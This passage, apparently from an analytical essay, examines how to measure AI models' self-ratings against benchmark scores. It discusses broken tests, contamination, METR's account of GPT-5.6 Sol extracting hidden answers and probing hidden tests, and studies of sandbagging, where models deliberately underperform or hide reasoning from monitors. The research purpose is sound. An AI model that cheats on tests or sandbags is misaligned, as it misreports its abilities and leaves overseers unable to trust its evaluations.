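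35 / 70 = 50%,

and the gap falls from 38 to 23 points.

More generally, if a share b of the tasks can't be passed, a model with a measured success rate of A has a success rate of A / (1 − b) on the rest. The table shows this corrected rate for all three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, using the different estimates of the share of broken tasks.

| Share of tasks that can't be passed | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
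|---|---|---|---|
| None | +38 | +55 | +34 |
| 15% (independent audit, low) | +32 | +51 | +29 |
| 24% (independent audit, high) | +27 | +48 | +25 |
| 30% (OpenAI's overall estimate) | +23 | +46 | +22 |
| 34.1% (OpenAI's engineers) | +20 | +44 | +20 |

Tasks that are impossible to pass could account for the whole gap only if they made up 52% of the tasks for GPT, 71% for Gemini and 56% for Claude. No audit has found a share close to these.

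Nobody knows how many of the 100 sampled tasks were broken. If the sample came from the public set and 30% of that set is broken, the sample could by chance include about 22 to 38 broken tasks. GPT's gap on the sound tasks would then be between about 17 and 28 points, not counting the uncertainty in the 35% success rate.

Both assumptions behind the 23-point figure are also open to doubt. Models do pass some broken tasks. The best model scores 80.3% on the public set, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. If some of GPT's 35 successes came from broken tasks, its success rate on sound tasks was below 50% and the gap was larger than 23 points.

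GPT's forecasts may also have differed between sound and broken tasks. If vague descriptions lowered its average forecast to 60% on the broken tasks, its average on the sound ones must have been about 79%, and the gap on those would be 29 points. But its forecasts differed little between successes and failures, so the difference between sound and broken tasks may well have been small.

Dropping the broken tasks doesn't show whether GPT's fixes for them were correct. If all 30 fixes were correct and the tests wrongly rejected them, GPT's success rate would be 65%, only 8 points below its forecast. The gap can't be smaller than that if 30% of the tasks are broken and every other task was graded correctly. But GPT would have to have solved every broken task and only half of the sound ones, which seems unlikely.

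At least some of the rejected fixes were wrong. One task from Kaddour and colleagues' study required a change to a search identifier in OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. An agent asked to review the fix gave it an 85% chance of being correct. A second agent, told to look for problems, found that the program would still leave the new field out of its results, and put the chance at 25%. The fix failed the tests, and the second agent's finding suggests that this result was correct.

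### Passing the tests without doing usable work

Lenient tests, by contrast, overstate a model's ability. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example from seaborn, a Python package for drawing charts. One of its functions mishandled missing values when fitting a curve to x and y data. The benchmark's test covered only the case where both x and y had missing values, so it accepted an incorrect fix from an IBM agent.

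Estimates of these error rates vary. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues, who examined three coding systems on SWE-bench Verified and found that 7.8% of the fixes that passed were wrong. If a model passes 60% of the problems and 7.8% of those passes are wrong, its corrected success rate is about 55%. A self-rating of 60% would look exact but be about 5 points too high.

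Some false passes come from the software that reads the test results rather than from the tests. *UTBoost* (2025) reports that SWE-bench's original program for reading results missed many of them, including the results of 55 tests on one Django problem. After correcting the program, the researchers found 79 wrong fixes that had counted as passes on SWE-bench Verified.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a way to strengthen weak tests by generating plausible but wrong fixes that pass the existing tests, then writing new tests to catch them. This doesn't help when the existing tests reject correct fixes. The researchers assume that any correct fix will pass the original tests, which OpenAI's audit contradicts. Adding tests to a benchmark that already rejects correct work can expose more inflated self-ratings but still leave some accurate ones looking too high.

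A fix can also pass good tests and still be unsuitable for use. METR asked four maintainers from three of the software projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 fixes written by five AI models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each fix. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

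To allow for inconsistency among reviewers, METR also had the maintainers review 47 human fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its fixes accepted, for example, would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were on average about 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores.

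Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of problems, has an adjusted maintainer score of 36% and rates itself at 60%. Its self-rating is accurate if the model was asked "Will your code pass the tests?" and 24 points too high if it was asked "Will the project accept your code?" The maintainers rejected some fixes for poor style and others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem, so the gap comes partly from incorrect code and partly from a higher standard of work.

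METR doesn't treat the 24 points as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after comments, and better prompting might have fixed many style problems. The maintainers also couldn't run their usual automatic checks. The acceptance rate is therefore a good criterion for someone who wants to merge a model's first attempt unchanged, but it may understate what the model would achieve with a reviewer's help.

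### Detecting contamination with fresh tests

Lenient tests accept bad work, but contamination lets a model produce good work it could not have produced without seeing the answer. Kapoor and colleagues point out that removing exact copies of test items from the training data isn't enough to prevent this, because close paraphrases can leak in too.

One way to detect contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones and compare the scores. Memorising the old questions can raise a model's score only on those questions. The best-known example is GSM1k, which the company Scale AI published in 2024 as a counterpart to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both.

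A drop in score is evidence of contamination only if the new questions aren't harder. A model trained before the old test was published can help check this, because it can't have memorised the answers. Suppose a recent model scores 90% on the old test and 78% on the new one, while the earlier model scores 64% and 60%. The earlier model's drop suggests that the new questions are about 4 points harder, so contamination would account for about 8 of the 12 points the recent model lost. This estimate is approximate, because harder questions may affect strong and weak models differently.

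If the recent model forecasts a score of 85%, it appears to underrate itself by 5 points on the old test and overrate itself by 7 on the new one. The old score of 90% would be the right criterion if the question were about the old test itself, because remembering the answers helps the model pass it. For a question about maths problems of that kind, the new score is the better criterion.

A matching set of coding problems is harder to write, because each problem needs a realistic fault in a real project. The planted faults in *Incident-Arena* had no older matching set, so they can't show how much memorization had raised earlier scores. OpenAI instead looked for signs that models had memorized SWE-bench Verified problems.

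For each problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns trying to get another model to reveal details it could know only from training. The models tested were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A separate model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the details away. All three tested models reproduced parts of the original descriptions or fixes for some problems. Gemini, given only a problem's identifier, wrote out details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. Claude recalled a programmer's comment word for word.

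Recall of this kind shows that a model saw some of the problems, but not how much they raised its score. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems the company had identified as almost impossible, which gives a better indication of the size of the effect. In one, the hidden tests required a setting named edit_only that the description didn't ask for. The model recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced a setting by that name.

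Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on a benchmark of 500. If GPT-5.2 solved all of them from memory, that memory raised its score by 6.2 points. But a fair test might have accepted other correct fixes, and the model might have written some of those unaided. Contamination and overly strict tests can therefore partly cancel out in a score, and correcting only one of them could make the criterion less accurate.

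OpenAI found fewer and weaker signs that models had memorized SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions during the test from the projects' histories of code changes.

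### Cheating and the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Copying from a project's history raises a score much as contamination does, but the tester can sometimes see it in the record of the run and must then decide how to count that run. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, with 40 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 30 successes by cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (40 out of 70) if the tester discards the runs with cheating. A self-rating of 60% is too high by the first rule, too low by the second and about right by the third.

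The choice made a large difference when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

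Suppose Sol gives itself a 60% chance of success on tasks that take a person 40 hours. The table shows what each of the three estimates would mean for that self-rating. A time horizon alone doesn't determine the success rate on tasks of another length, so the table uses a simple curve in which the odds of success equal the horizon divided by the task's length. This curve is an illustration, not METR's own calculation.

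| How cheating counts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Success on 40-hour tasks (illustrative) | Gap for a rating of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 22% | +38 |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 64% | −4 |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 87% | Below −27 |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measure of Sol's ability. It usually counts cheating as failure. This avoids crediting the model with work it didn't do, but it treats a task the model chose to cheat on as one it couldn't do honestly. The true horizon could therefore be longer than 11.3 hours. It could also be shorter, because cheating that METR failed to detect counted as success.

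Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones it attempted honestly. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most useful for the estimate, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as success is the weakest option if the self-rating is about doing the task. By Harding and Sharadin's test, a model that copies a hidden answer isn't "trying" to solve the problem, so its success is no evidence that it could. METR also thought, based on Sol's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, that its abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, which makes a horizon of more than 270 hours hard to believe.

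OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. The report isn't obviously flattering to OpenAI, since it describes a model that cheats often and sometimes conceals misbehaviour.

Cheating also makes the rating question ambiguous. If a tester asks "What is the chance that you will pass this task?", a model that is likely to find the hidden tests can correctly give a high figure, even if it couldn't do the work. The tester should therefore specify in the question that only solutions within the rules count, and include the same rules in the task instructions. METR believes that the wording of both the task and the surrounding prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so a warning only in the rating question could create a mismatch between the behavior the model is rating and its behavior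 on the test.

The most direct remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks. If the model then succeeds without cheating, counting the first run as a failure understated its ability. Repeated failure despite a serious attempt would mean that the earlier pass hid a limitation. Until then, a researcher can report the gap both ways, with cheating counted as failure and as success. For the illustrative 60% rating, the gap runs from +38 to below −27 points, so we can't tell from Sol's results whether that rating was inflated.

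## Models that hold back on the test

Even if testers close every loophole and correct every mark, a score will be too low if the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

### Telling sandbagging from other failures

A grading program can record the same zero on a chemistry question for four different reasons. The model may have openly refused to answer. It may have answered a different question because the prompt was too vague, which better elicitation could fix. It may have tried and made a mistake. Or it may have worked out the correct answer and given a wrong one, which is sandbagging.

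Testers can deal with open refusals fairly directly. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for dangerous abilities in 2026, it also ran the biology tests on a version it had trained not to refuse. Disguised refusals are harder. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes leading models that answered harmful requests with text that sounded dangerous but was subtly wrong. The answers fooled every output-only monitor the researchers tried. Testers measuring dangerous knowledge could mistake such errors for ignorance.

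A very low score doesn't prove sandbagging. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used prompts designed to make models underperform. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0% on a coding benchmark and a general-knowledge benchmark, but the paper excluded it because it seemed to have produced no valid answers.

### Four cases

Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of problems when it tries and 45% when it holds back. A tester asks what share it could solve at full effort, and the model answers either 80% or 45%.

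| Self-rating | Effort on the test | Score | Measured gap | Error relative to full ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Full | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | Withheld | 45% | +35 | 0 |
| 45% | Full | 80% | −35 | −35 |
| 45% | Withheld | 45% | 0 | −35 |

Suppose a model could score 80% on a test but holds back and scores 45%. If it rates itself at 80%, it appears to overrate itself by 35 points, although the rating is right. A self-rating of 45% would look well calibrated despite being 35 points too low. Testers are more likely to miss this second error, because a rating that matches the score gives them no reason to investigate. A model hiding an ability would need to keep both its score and its self-rating low, so agreement between them doesn't confirm either one.

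The right self-rating also depends on whether the tester asks what the model will score or what it could score. Suppose a model can answer 80 of 100 questions but deliberately misses 35 of those 80. If the tester asks what it will score, 45% is the right answer. The model could even forecast every question perfectly, partly because it decides which questions to miss. If it puts its chance of being marked correct at 100% on the 45 questions it will get right and at 0% on the other 55, its calibration error is zero and its AUROC is 1.

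### Underperformance that researchers build in

Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that models can underperform selectively when instructed to. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they told a model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so, although it readily gave the correct answers under control instructions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) confirms that models can underperform in this way without getting worse at harmless tasks.

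A model that holds back in only one subject can look as if it misjudges its ability there. Suppose a model correctly rates its ability at 80% in both history and virology but holds back on the virology test. It will look overconfident about virology but not history.

Researchers can also train a model to underperform. A password-locked model answers badly unless its prompt contains a password, such as a particular string of text. Researchers can measure the hidden performance by comparing the model's scores with and without the password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that further training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, required a few hundred examples. When the examples were often wrong, performance stayed lower no matter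 how many the researchers used.

These experiments show that models can hold back, but not how often they do so without being instructed or specially trained to. Much of the research has this limitation. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews studies of hidden ability that rely largely on models researchers built to underperform.

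### What models do without an instruction

Some experiments give a model a reason to hold back without telling it to. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes one in which a model with the goal of advancing mathematical research was told that it would not be deployed if it answered more than 50% of the questions correctly. The model did worse than it did without this information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, and its *All Science Papers* lists sandbagging among the covert behaviours it found in leading models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Opus. The list covers several behaviours and several models, so it doesn't establish that each model sandbagged.

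Researchers disagree about why models hold back. A model that does so after learning of a 50% limit may be trying to get deployed, or it may have concluded that the user wants a low score.

The LessWrong post *stress testing deliberative alignment for anti scheming* reports a sandbagging test that gave the model no goal. A version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained against covert behaviour sandbagged in none of 600 samples. After further training to improve its abilities, it sandbagged in 14 of 600 (2.3%). The researchers left this analysis out of their final paper because they hadn't had time to validate it fully.

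Evidence of sandbagging in ordinary evaluations is much weaker. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no model openly reasoning about underperforming on purpose. In a few cases, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. AISI acknowledges that its monitors may miss some kinds of sandbagging.

Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts from its tests of Mythos Preview, and a researcher reviewed the 20 most suspicious. One showed possible sandbagging. The model had found the answers to a prediction task and could have submitted almost perfect predictions, but it submitted less accurate ones to avoid looking like it had cheated. Anthropic doesn't consider this a central example of sandbagging, because the model's stated aim wasn't to appear less capable. Holding back also wouldn't have made a self-rating look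 inflated, because the task was scored as pass or fail and, by the model's own reasoning, the weaker submission would easily pass.

In four other transcripts, the model found a way to cheat, decided against it and submitted a lower-scoring answer. If the self-rating is about success within the rules, the lower score is the right one to compare it with.

Both reviews relied heavily on what the models wrote. The reviews are evidence that models rarely reason openly about sandbagging in ordinary tests, but a model could hold back without writing about it.

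### The below-chance test

Clinical neuropsychologists can test whether a patient may be faking a memory problem by showing them, say, 100 pictures and later asking them to pick each one out of a pair. Someone who remembers nothing will guess and get about 50 right. Guessing produces a score of 35 or lower only about 0.2% of the time, so a patient who scores 35 very probably recognised some of the pictures and deliberately chose the wrong ones.

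The test detects only extreme underperformance. A patient who pretends to remember nothing and guesses every time will score about 50 and go undetected. The model in the four cases would also go undetected, because its score of 45% is far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried the method on three small language models. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, so guessing would score 10%. When Cacioli told the models to "deliberately underperform", none scored below 10% in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%. The models' results differed in psychology.

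| Model | Honest answers | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57.6% | 41.8% | 34.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.2% | 61.6% | 5.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 62.6% | 60.4% | 3.0% |

Qwen and Phi largely ignored the instruction to underperform. But they scored well below chance when Cacioli told them to pick the option least likely to be correct, so they could steer away from correct answers. This is weaker evidence of knowledge with ten options than it would be with two, because a model can avoid the correct answer without knowing which one it is, as long as it can tell that another option is worse.

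Llama changed its behaviour, but mostly by favouring certain answer positions. Across the four subjects, it chose option E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 33 points when it was supposed to underperform.

The options had stayed in the same order throughout, so E and F might have contained tempting wrong answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, tested this by rotating the options. Under the instruction to underperform, Llama chose E 51.2% of the time in the original order and 49.9% after rotation. After rotation, it scored 72.1% on questions where the correct answer was at E and 4.3% where it was at A. But it picked the same letter before and after rotation on only 37.3% of individual questions, below the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as confirmation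 of a fixed positional rule.

With the options in their original order, the instruction lowered Llama's overall score from 38.0% to 21.7%. A self-rating of 38% would then look 16 points too high, and that gap would depend partly on where the test's writers had put the correct answers. An unusual preference for certain positions might help testers notice that a model is holding back. But only one small model showed this preference clearly, and more capable models may hold back without leaving such a pattern.

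### How well evaluators detected sandbagging

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could identify models that held back. One team prepared five models and deliberately made them hard to classify. Two, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked, and the other three were benign. A second team had 160 person-hours to examine the models without knowing which were which.

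The evaluators classified only one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three benign models and concluded that only Cedar should be deployed. One of the benign models, Yew, behaved exactly like a small model they had as a trusted reference, yet they put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. They had expected Yew to be more capable, so they found its ordinary weaknesses suspicious. A researcher who expects a model to be strong could likewise blame sandbagging when the model scores below an inflated self-rating.

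Better prompts didn't reliably show which models were sandbagging, because they often improved benign models as much as sandbagging ones. In a second phase, the evaluators had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They trained a model on one correct worked example from a test and measured its score again. Cedar improved so much that they identified it correctly, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time to try the method on the hacking challenges where Oak held back.

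Later analysis showed that the method would have worked on Oak too. Training on a single example from the relevant test raised both sandbagging models to at least the performance they showed with their passwords. Training Oak on other tasks had almost no effect on its hacking score, and training models not to refuse requests didn't improve any of them.

Raising a low score was easier than finding out why it was low. Training also raised one benign model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points. Oak's hacking score rose by about 35 points with training but only 13 with its password, so the gain from training overstated how much it had been withholding. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the moves in the example.

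Taylor and colleagues recommend using this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, rather than relying on detection. They caution that password-locked models may be easier to restore to full performance than models that hold back for other reasons. The study also can't provide a general detection rate, because it involved only one team of evaluators and ten models, five of them from a trial round.

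### What an evaluator may claim

Let R be the self-rating, A the measured success rate and F the success rate that the same model would achieve at full effort. Holding back makes A lower than F, so A is a lower bound on F, and

R − F ≤ R − A.

If a model may be withholding effort, the gap between its self-rating and its score is an upper bound on how much it overrates its full ability. For a model that rates itself at 80% and scores 45%, full ability could be anywhere from 45% to 100%. The self-rating could therefore be anywhere from 20 points too low to 35 points too high, so the evaluator can't tell whether the model overrates itself.

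As with elicited performance, a rating below the score is firmer evidence of underrating than a rating above it is of overrating, because if the model held back, its actual ability is even further above its rating. Sandbagging can make an accurate self-rating look inflated or hide one that is too low, but it can't hide an inflated one.

Kaddour and colleagues found a 38-point gap for GPT-5.2-Codex on 100 coding tasks. Withheld effort could explain the whole gap only if the model had deliberately failed about 38 tasks it could have solved. The searches by AISI and Anthropic found nothing like that in other models, so overrating is a much more likely explanation for most of the gap.

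The bound also depends on the score being a true lower bound. Luck, cheating, contamination, lenient grading or training meant to recover hidden ability can raise A above F. Suppose Oak rated itself at 50% on the hacking challenges and scored 30% without its password. Both figures are invented, but Taylor and colleagues measured the improvements in the table.

| Measurement | Score | Gap for a self-rating of 50% |
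|---|---|---|
| Without the password | 30% | +20 |
| With the password | 43% | +7 |
| After training on one example | 65% | −15 |

If the password score is Oak's full ability, its self-rating is 7 points too high. The original gap of +20 is an upper bound on that error, but the gap after training is not, because training raised Oak's score above what it could do when it rated itself. An evaluator without the password should report both scores and use only the score from before training for the upper bound.

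## Measuring self-favouring without an ability score

A researcher can test whether a model favours itself without knowing how able it is. Suppose a model puts the chance that an answer is correct at 80% when the answer appears to be its own, and at 65% when the same answer appears to be someone else's. The answer is equally likely to be correct either way. If that chance is A, the difference between the two gaps is

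(80 − A) − (65 − A) = 15 points,

whatever A is. Broken tests, weak prompts and sandbagging can't produce those 15 points, because they affect only the estimate of A.

For the same reason, the difference can't show that either rating is too high. If the answer has a 90% chance of being correct, both ratings are too low, and the one that favours the model is closer to the truth.

### Claiming to know things that don't exist

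In 1972, Phillips and Clancy asked people how familiar they were with a list of invented consumer items and added up the claims. Claiming to know something that doesn't exist is called over-claiming. Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, mixed invented items with real ones so that one set of answers would measure both people's knowledge and their tendency to exaggerate it.

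The questionnaire lists 150 names, events, books, products and other items in ten categories. In each category, 12 items are real and three are invented but plausible. People rate their familiarity with each item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well").

Paulhus and colleagues score the ratings with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two kinds of item apart from how readily they say yes. Let H be the share of real items that a person claims to know, and F the share of invented items. The standard formulas are

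knowledge (d′) = z(H) − z(F)

bias = [z(H) + z(F)] / 2,

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve: 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Textbooks usually put a minus sign in front of the bias formula and call the result c. Paulhus and colleagues reverse it so that a higher score means more claiming.

| Person (invented) | Real items claimed | Invented items claimed | Knowledge | Bias |
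|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 84% | 16% | 1.99 | 0 |
| David | 93% | 31% | 1.97 | +0.49 |
| Elif | 93% | 7% | 2.95 | 0 |

David claims to know as many real items as Elif, but his claims about invented items show that he knows about as much as Carla and is more willing to say that he knows something.

In a pilot with 44 students, the knowledge score correlated 0.48 with IQ, and the bias score correlated 0.40 with how knowledgeable the students thought they were. Both scores were fairly stable when the students repeated the test eight weeks later. In larger studies, the bias score agreed with other measures of self-enhancement and was unrelated to cognitive ability. It remained valid when the researchers warned people that some items were invented.

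An honest person can have a bias above zero. Four fifths of the items are real, so someone who knows this and wants to be right as often as possible should lean towards yes when unsure. For a person with a knowledge score of 2, the best bias is ln(4)/2, or about +0.69, which is higher than David's. The bias score is therefore better for comparing people who take the same test than for judging one person.

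A tester could give language models the same kind of test using, for example, real and invented Python packages. The invented names would have to be new, because a model's training data may include text about the published questionnaire, and the tester would have to check that no real package has any of those names. The test would involve no coding, so the choice of tools, number of attempts or grading rule couldn't affect the result. But it would measure claims of familiarity rather than forecasts of success. A model could claim to know several invented packages and still estimate accurately how many programming tasks it can solve.

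### The same answer from the assistant or the user

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, some from the user and some from the assistant, which is the model's own role. A researcher can write both. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) gave six open-weights models the same questions and answers twice, once with the answer in the assistant's turn and once with it in the user's turn. It measured in three ways how confident each model was that the answer was correct. The table shows how much higher confidence was on MMLU questions when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

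| How the researchers measured confidence | Six open-weights models (average) | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gives to "true" | +15.8 points | +7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | +18.1 points | +11.2 points |
| Choice from seven levels, "very low" to "very high" | +26.8 points | +22.2 points |

The effect was positive in every open-weights model, ranging from 1.5 to 46.1 points. It also appeared on maths problems and on questions without listed options. A tendency to agree with the user would have pushed the results in the opposite direction, by raising confidence in the user's answers.

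The models may have been making a reasonable inference from misleading evidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had them rate all four options for each question, including ones they would not have chosen. If a model usually gets 70% of such questions right, an answer it gave has a 70% chance of being correct, compared with 25% for an option picked at random. So when an option appears in the model's own turn, with no sign that a researcher put it there, the model has grounds for rating it higher. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly suggest that a model is confident in an answer because it would otherwise have given a different one.

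The prompts differed in wording as well as in the position of the answer. When asking for a percentage, the researchers wrote "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. Some of the effect could come from that wording, and using "the answer" in both versions would show how much.

The experiment can also show that ratings were too high, which is unusual for this kind of design. Exactly one of the four options is correct, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, the average total was about 198% to 315% when the options appeared in the assistant's turn, and about 135% to 243% when they appeared in the user's turn. The models therefore overrated the answers in both cases, and did so more when the answers seemed to be their own.

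This conclusion doesn't require an ability score, because the average option has a 25% chance of being correct by design. But the result covers all the options together. The options a model would choose are correct more often than the rest, so its confidence in those could still be about right.

### Supplied answers with no named author

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) varied the answer but kept its apparent author the same. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of short questions. In the assistant's turn, they wrote "Guess:" followed by an answer from the dataset's answer key or from another model, and let the tested model add only the probability that the answer was correct. They compared this probability with the tested model's confidence in its own answer to the same question. They never told the model who had written an answer.

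| Comparison on the same questions | Difference in confidence |
|---|---|
| Model's own wrong answer, compared with another model's wrong answer | +4.4 points |
| Model's own wrong answer, compared with the correct answer from the key | +0.8 points |
| Model's own correct answer, compared with the key's answer in different words | +0.5 points |
| Correct answer in the key's main wording, compared with another accepted wording | +11.4 points |

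The 4.4-point difference has a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.0 points, so chance can't explain it. It comes from 9,359 questions on which both answers were wrong, so a difference in correctness can't explain it either.

The models may not have been favouring their own work. Kim and Kang point out that the lean may reflect what the model believes rather than who wrote the answer. A model gives an answer because that answer seems likelier to it than the alternatives, so it should also give that answer a higher probability. A person who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will be more confident in "Sydney" than in "Melbourne" even if she has forgotten giving that answer.

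Familiar wording is another possible cause. The 11.4-point difference comes from TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer. The main form matched the model's own correct answer 77% of the time, compared with 18% for the first alternative. When the two forms were identical, confidence was nearly the same. Changing the wording of a correct answer affected confidence more than twice as much as replacing the model's own mistake with another model's.

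If models favoured anything they had written, they should also have preferred their own correct answers to the same answers in the answer key's wording. The difference was only 0.5 points, and the interval included zero. However, the models' average confidence in their own correct answers was 91%, which left little room for a preference to raise it.

A researcher could separate belief from apparent authorship by combining the two experiments. She would take a model's own answer and another model's answer, and present each both as the model's own and as someone else's. The confidence figures below are invented.

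| | Presented as the model's own | Presented as someone else's |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 85% | 75% |
| Another model's answer | 78% | 68% |

In this example, presenting an answer as the model's own adds 10 points, whether or not the model wrote it. The model's preference for the answer it wrote adds 7 points, however that answer is presented. Only the 10 points would be evidence that the model favours itself, and some of them could still come from the model inferring that its own answers are usually right.

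### Ratings from an assigned persona

Researchers can also assign a model a persona in the prompt. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all released in 2024, multiple-choice science questions in sets of ten. In one prompt they asked for the answers, and in another they asked only how many of the ten the model would get right. They then repeated both prompts with personas, such as an expert in the subject, a layman and a randomly chosen person.

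Estimates were higher for the expert and lower for the layman, although accuracy stayed about the same. The prompts for the answers and the estimates referred to different people, so this result may not show that confidence can change while ability doesn't. For the answers, the researchers told the model that it was a layman. For the estimate, they described a layman called A and asked how many questions A could answer. An estimate of three out of ten for A may be a good forecast for a real layman, even if the model gets seven right when playing one. The gap would then come from a mismatch between the question and the test, not from a change in how the model rates itself.

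Xu and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment with personas defined by race, gender and age. Both prompts addressed the model as "you", so the estimate and the answers had the same subject. Llama and Claude gave lower estimates when playing women than when playing men, again with little change in accuracy, while GPT-4o's estimates hardly varied. The results for race are harder to interpret, because the paper's introduction describes Asian personas as more confident than others, but its conclusion lists them among the personas that made most models underconfident.

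These models are old, and current ones may respond differently. But the gender result suggests that the rating question and the test should also use the same persona. Suppose a model gets six out of ten questions right under either of two personas, but estimates seven under one and six under the other. It would look overconfident under the first and accurate under the second, even though the persona had no effect on its score.

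### The model compared with AI agents in general

*Strangers to Themselves* compares models' forecasts about themselves with their forecasts about "capable AI agents in general". The researchers tested 12 versions of models from six companies, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Eight of the nine tests concerned conduct, such as lying under pressure. The ninth, called Capability, measured accuracy on 20 MMLU questions in each of 57 subjects. The researchers used 34 of these subjects to develop their methods and the other 23 for the final results.

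A model forecast its accuracy in each subject either from a description or after seeing the exact questions. The researchers scored the forecasts by their correlation with the model's actual accuracy across subjects. A high correlation means the model forecast higher scores in the subjects where it did better.

Naming the model made almost no difference to these correlations. With only a description, they were 0.06 for forecasts about itself and 0.10 for forecasts about AI agents in general. With the exact questions, they were 0.43 and 0.40. The correlation was higher for the average of the other models' forecasts about themselves, at 0.62, and highest for the average of their actual scores, at 0.83. A user who wants to know which subjects a model is weak in would therefore learn more from other models' test results than from asking the model.

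Naming the model did change the level of the forecasts. On Capability, models forecast scores for themselves that were higher than for AI agents in general, by 7 points with only a description and 2 points with the questions. On the six tests where a high rate meant bad conduct, they forecast lower rates for themselves, by 15 points with a description and 9 points with the exact test items. Models therefore leaned towards the more flattering answer rather than the higher number. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the final results, so it needs confirmation in a new study.

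### Noise ceilings and the 4% figure

A low correlation could mean that models don't know their own strengths, or that there is little to know. The researchers separated these possibilities with a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could expect. A score on 20 questions is partly luck, so even someone who knew a model's true success rate in every subject wouldn't predict its measured scores exactly.

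They estimated the ceiling by simulation. For each subject, they took the model's measured score, treated it as the true success rate, and generated two new sets of results. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets across subjects. They did this 300 times, and the average correlation gave the reliability of the scores. The noise ceiling is

c = √reliability.

The ceiling is the square root of the reliability because luck affects both simulated sets, while a perfect forecast contains no luck and is compared with only one noisy set of scores. If the reliability is 0.72, the ceiling is about 0.85, and a forecast with a correlation of 0.43 reaches about half of it. The researchers excluded any result with a reliability below 0.5, because luck would then account for most of the variation.

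They used the ceiling to estimate how much of a model's pattern of strengths is its own. If r is the correlation between the model's scores and the average scores of the other models, the share specific to that model is

1 − (r/c)².

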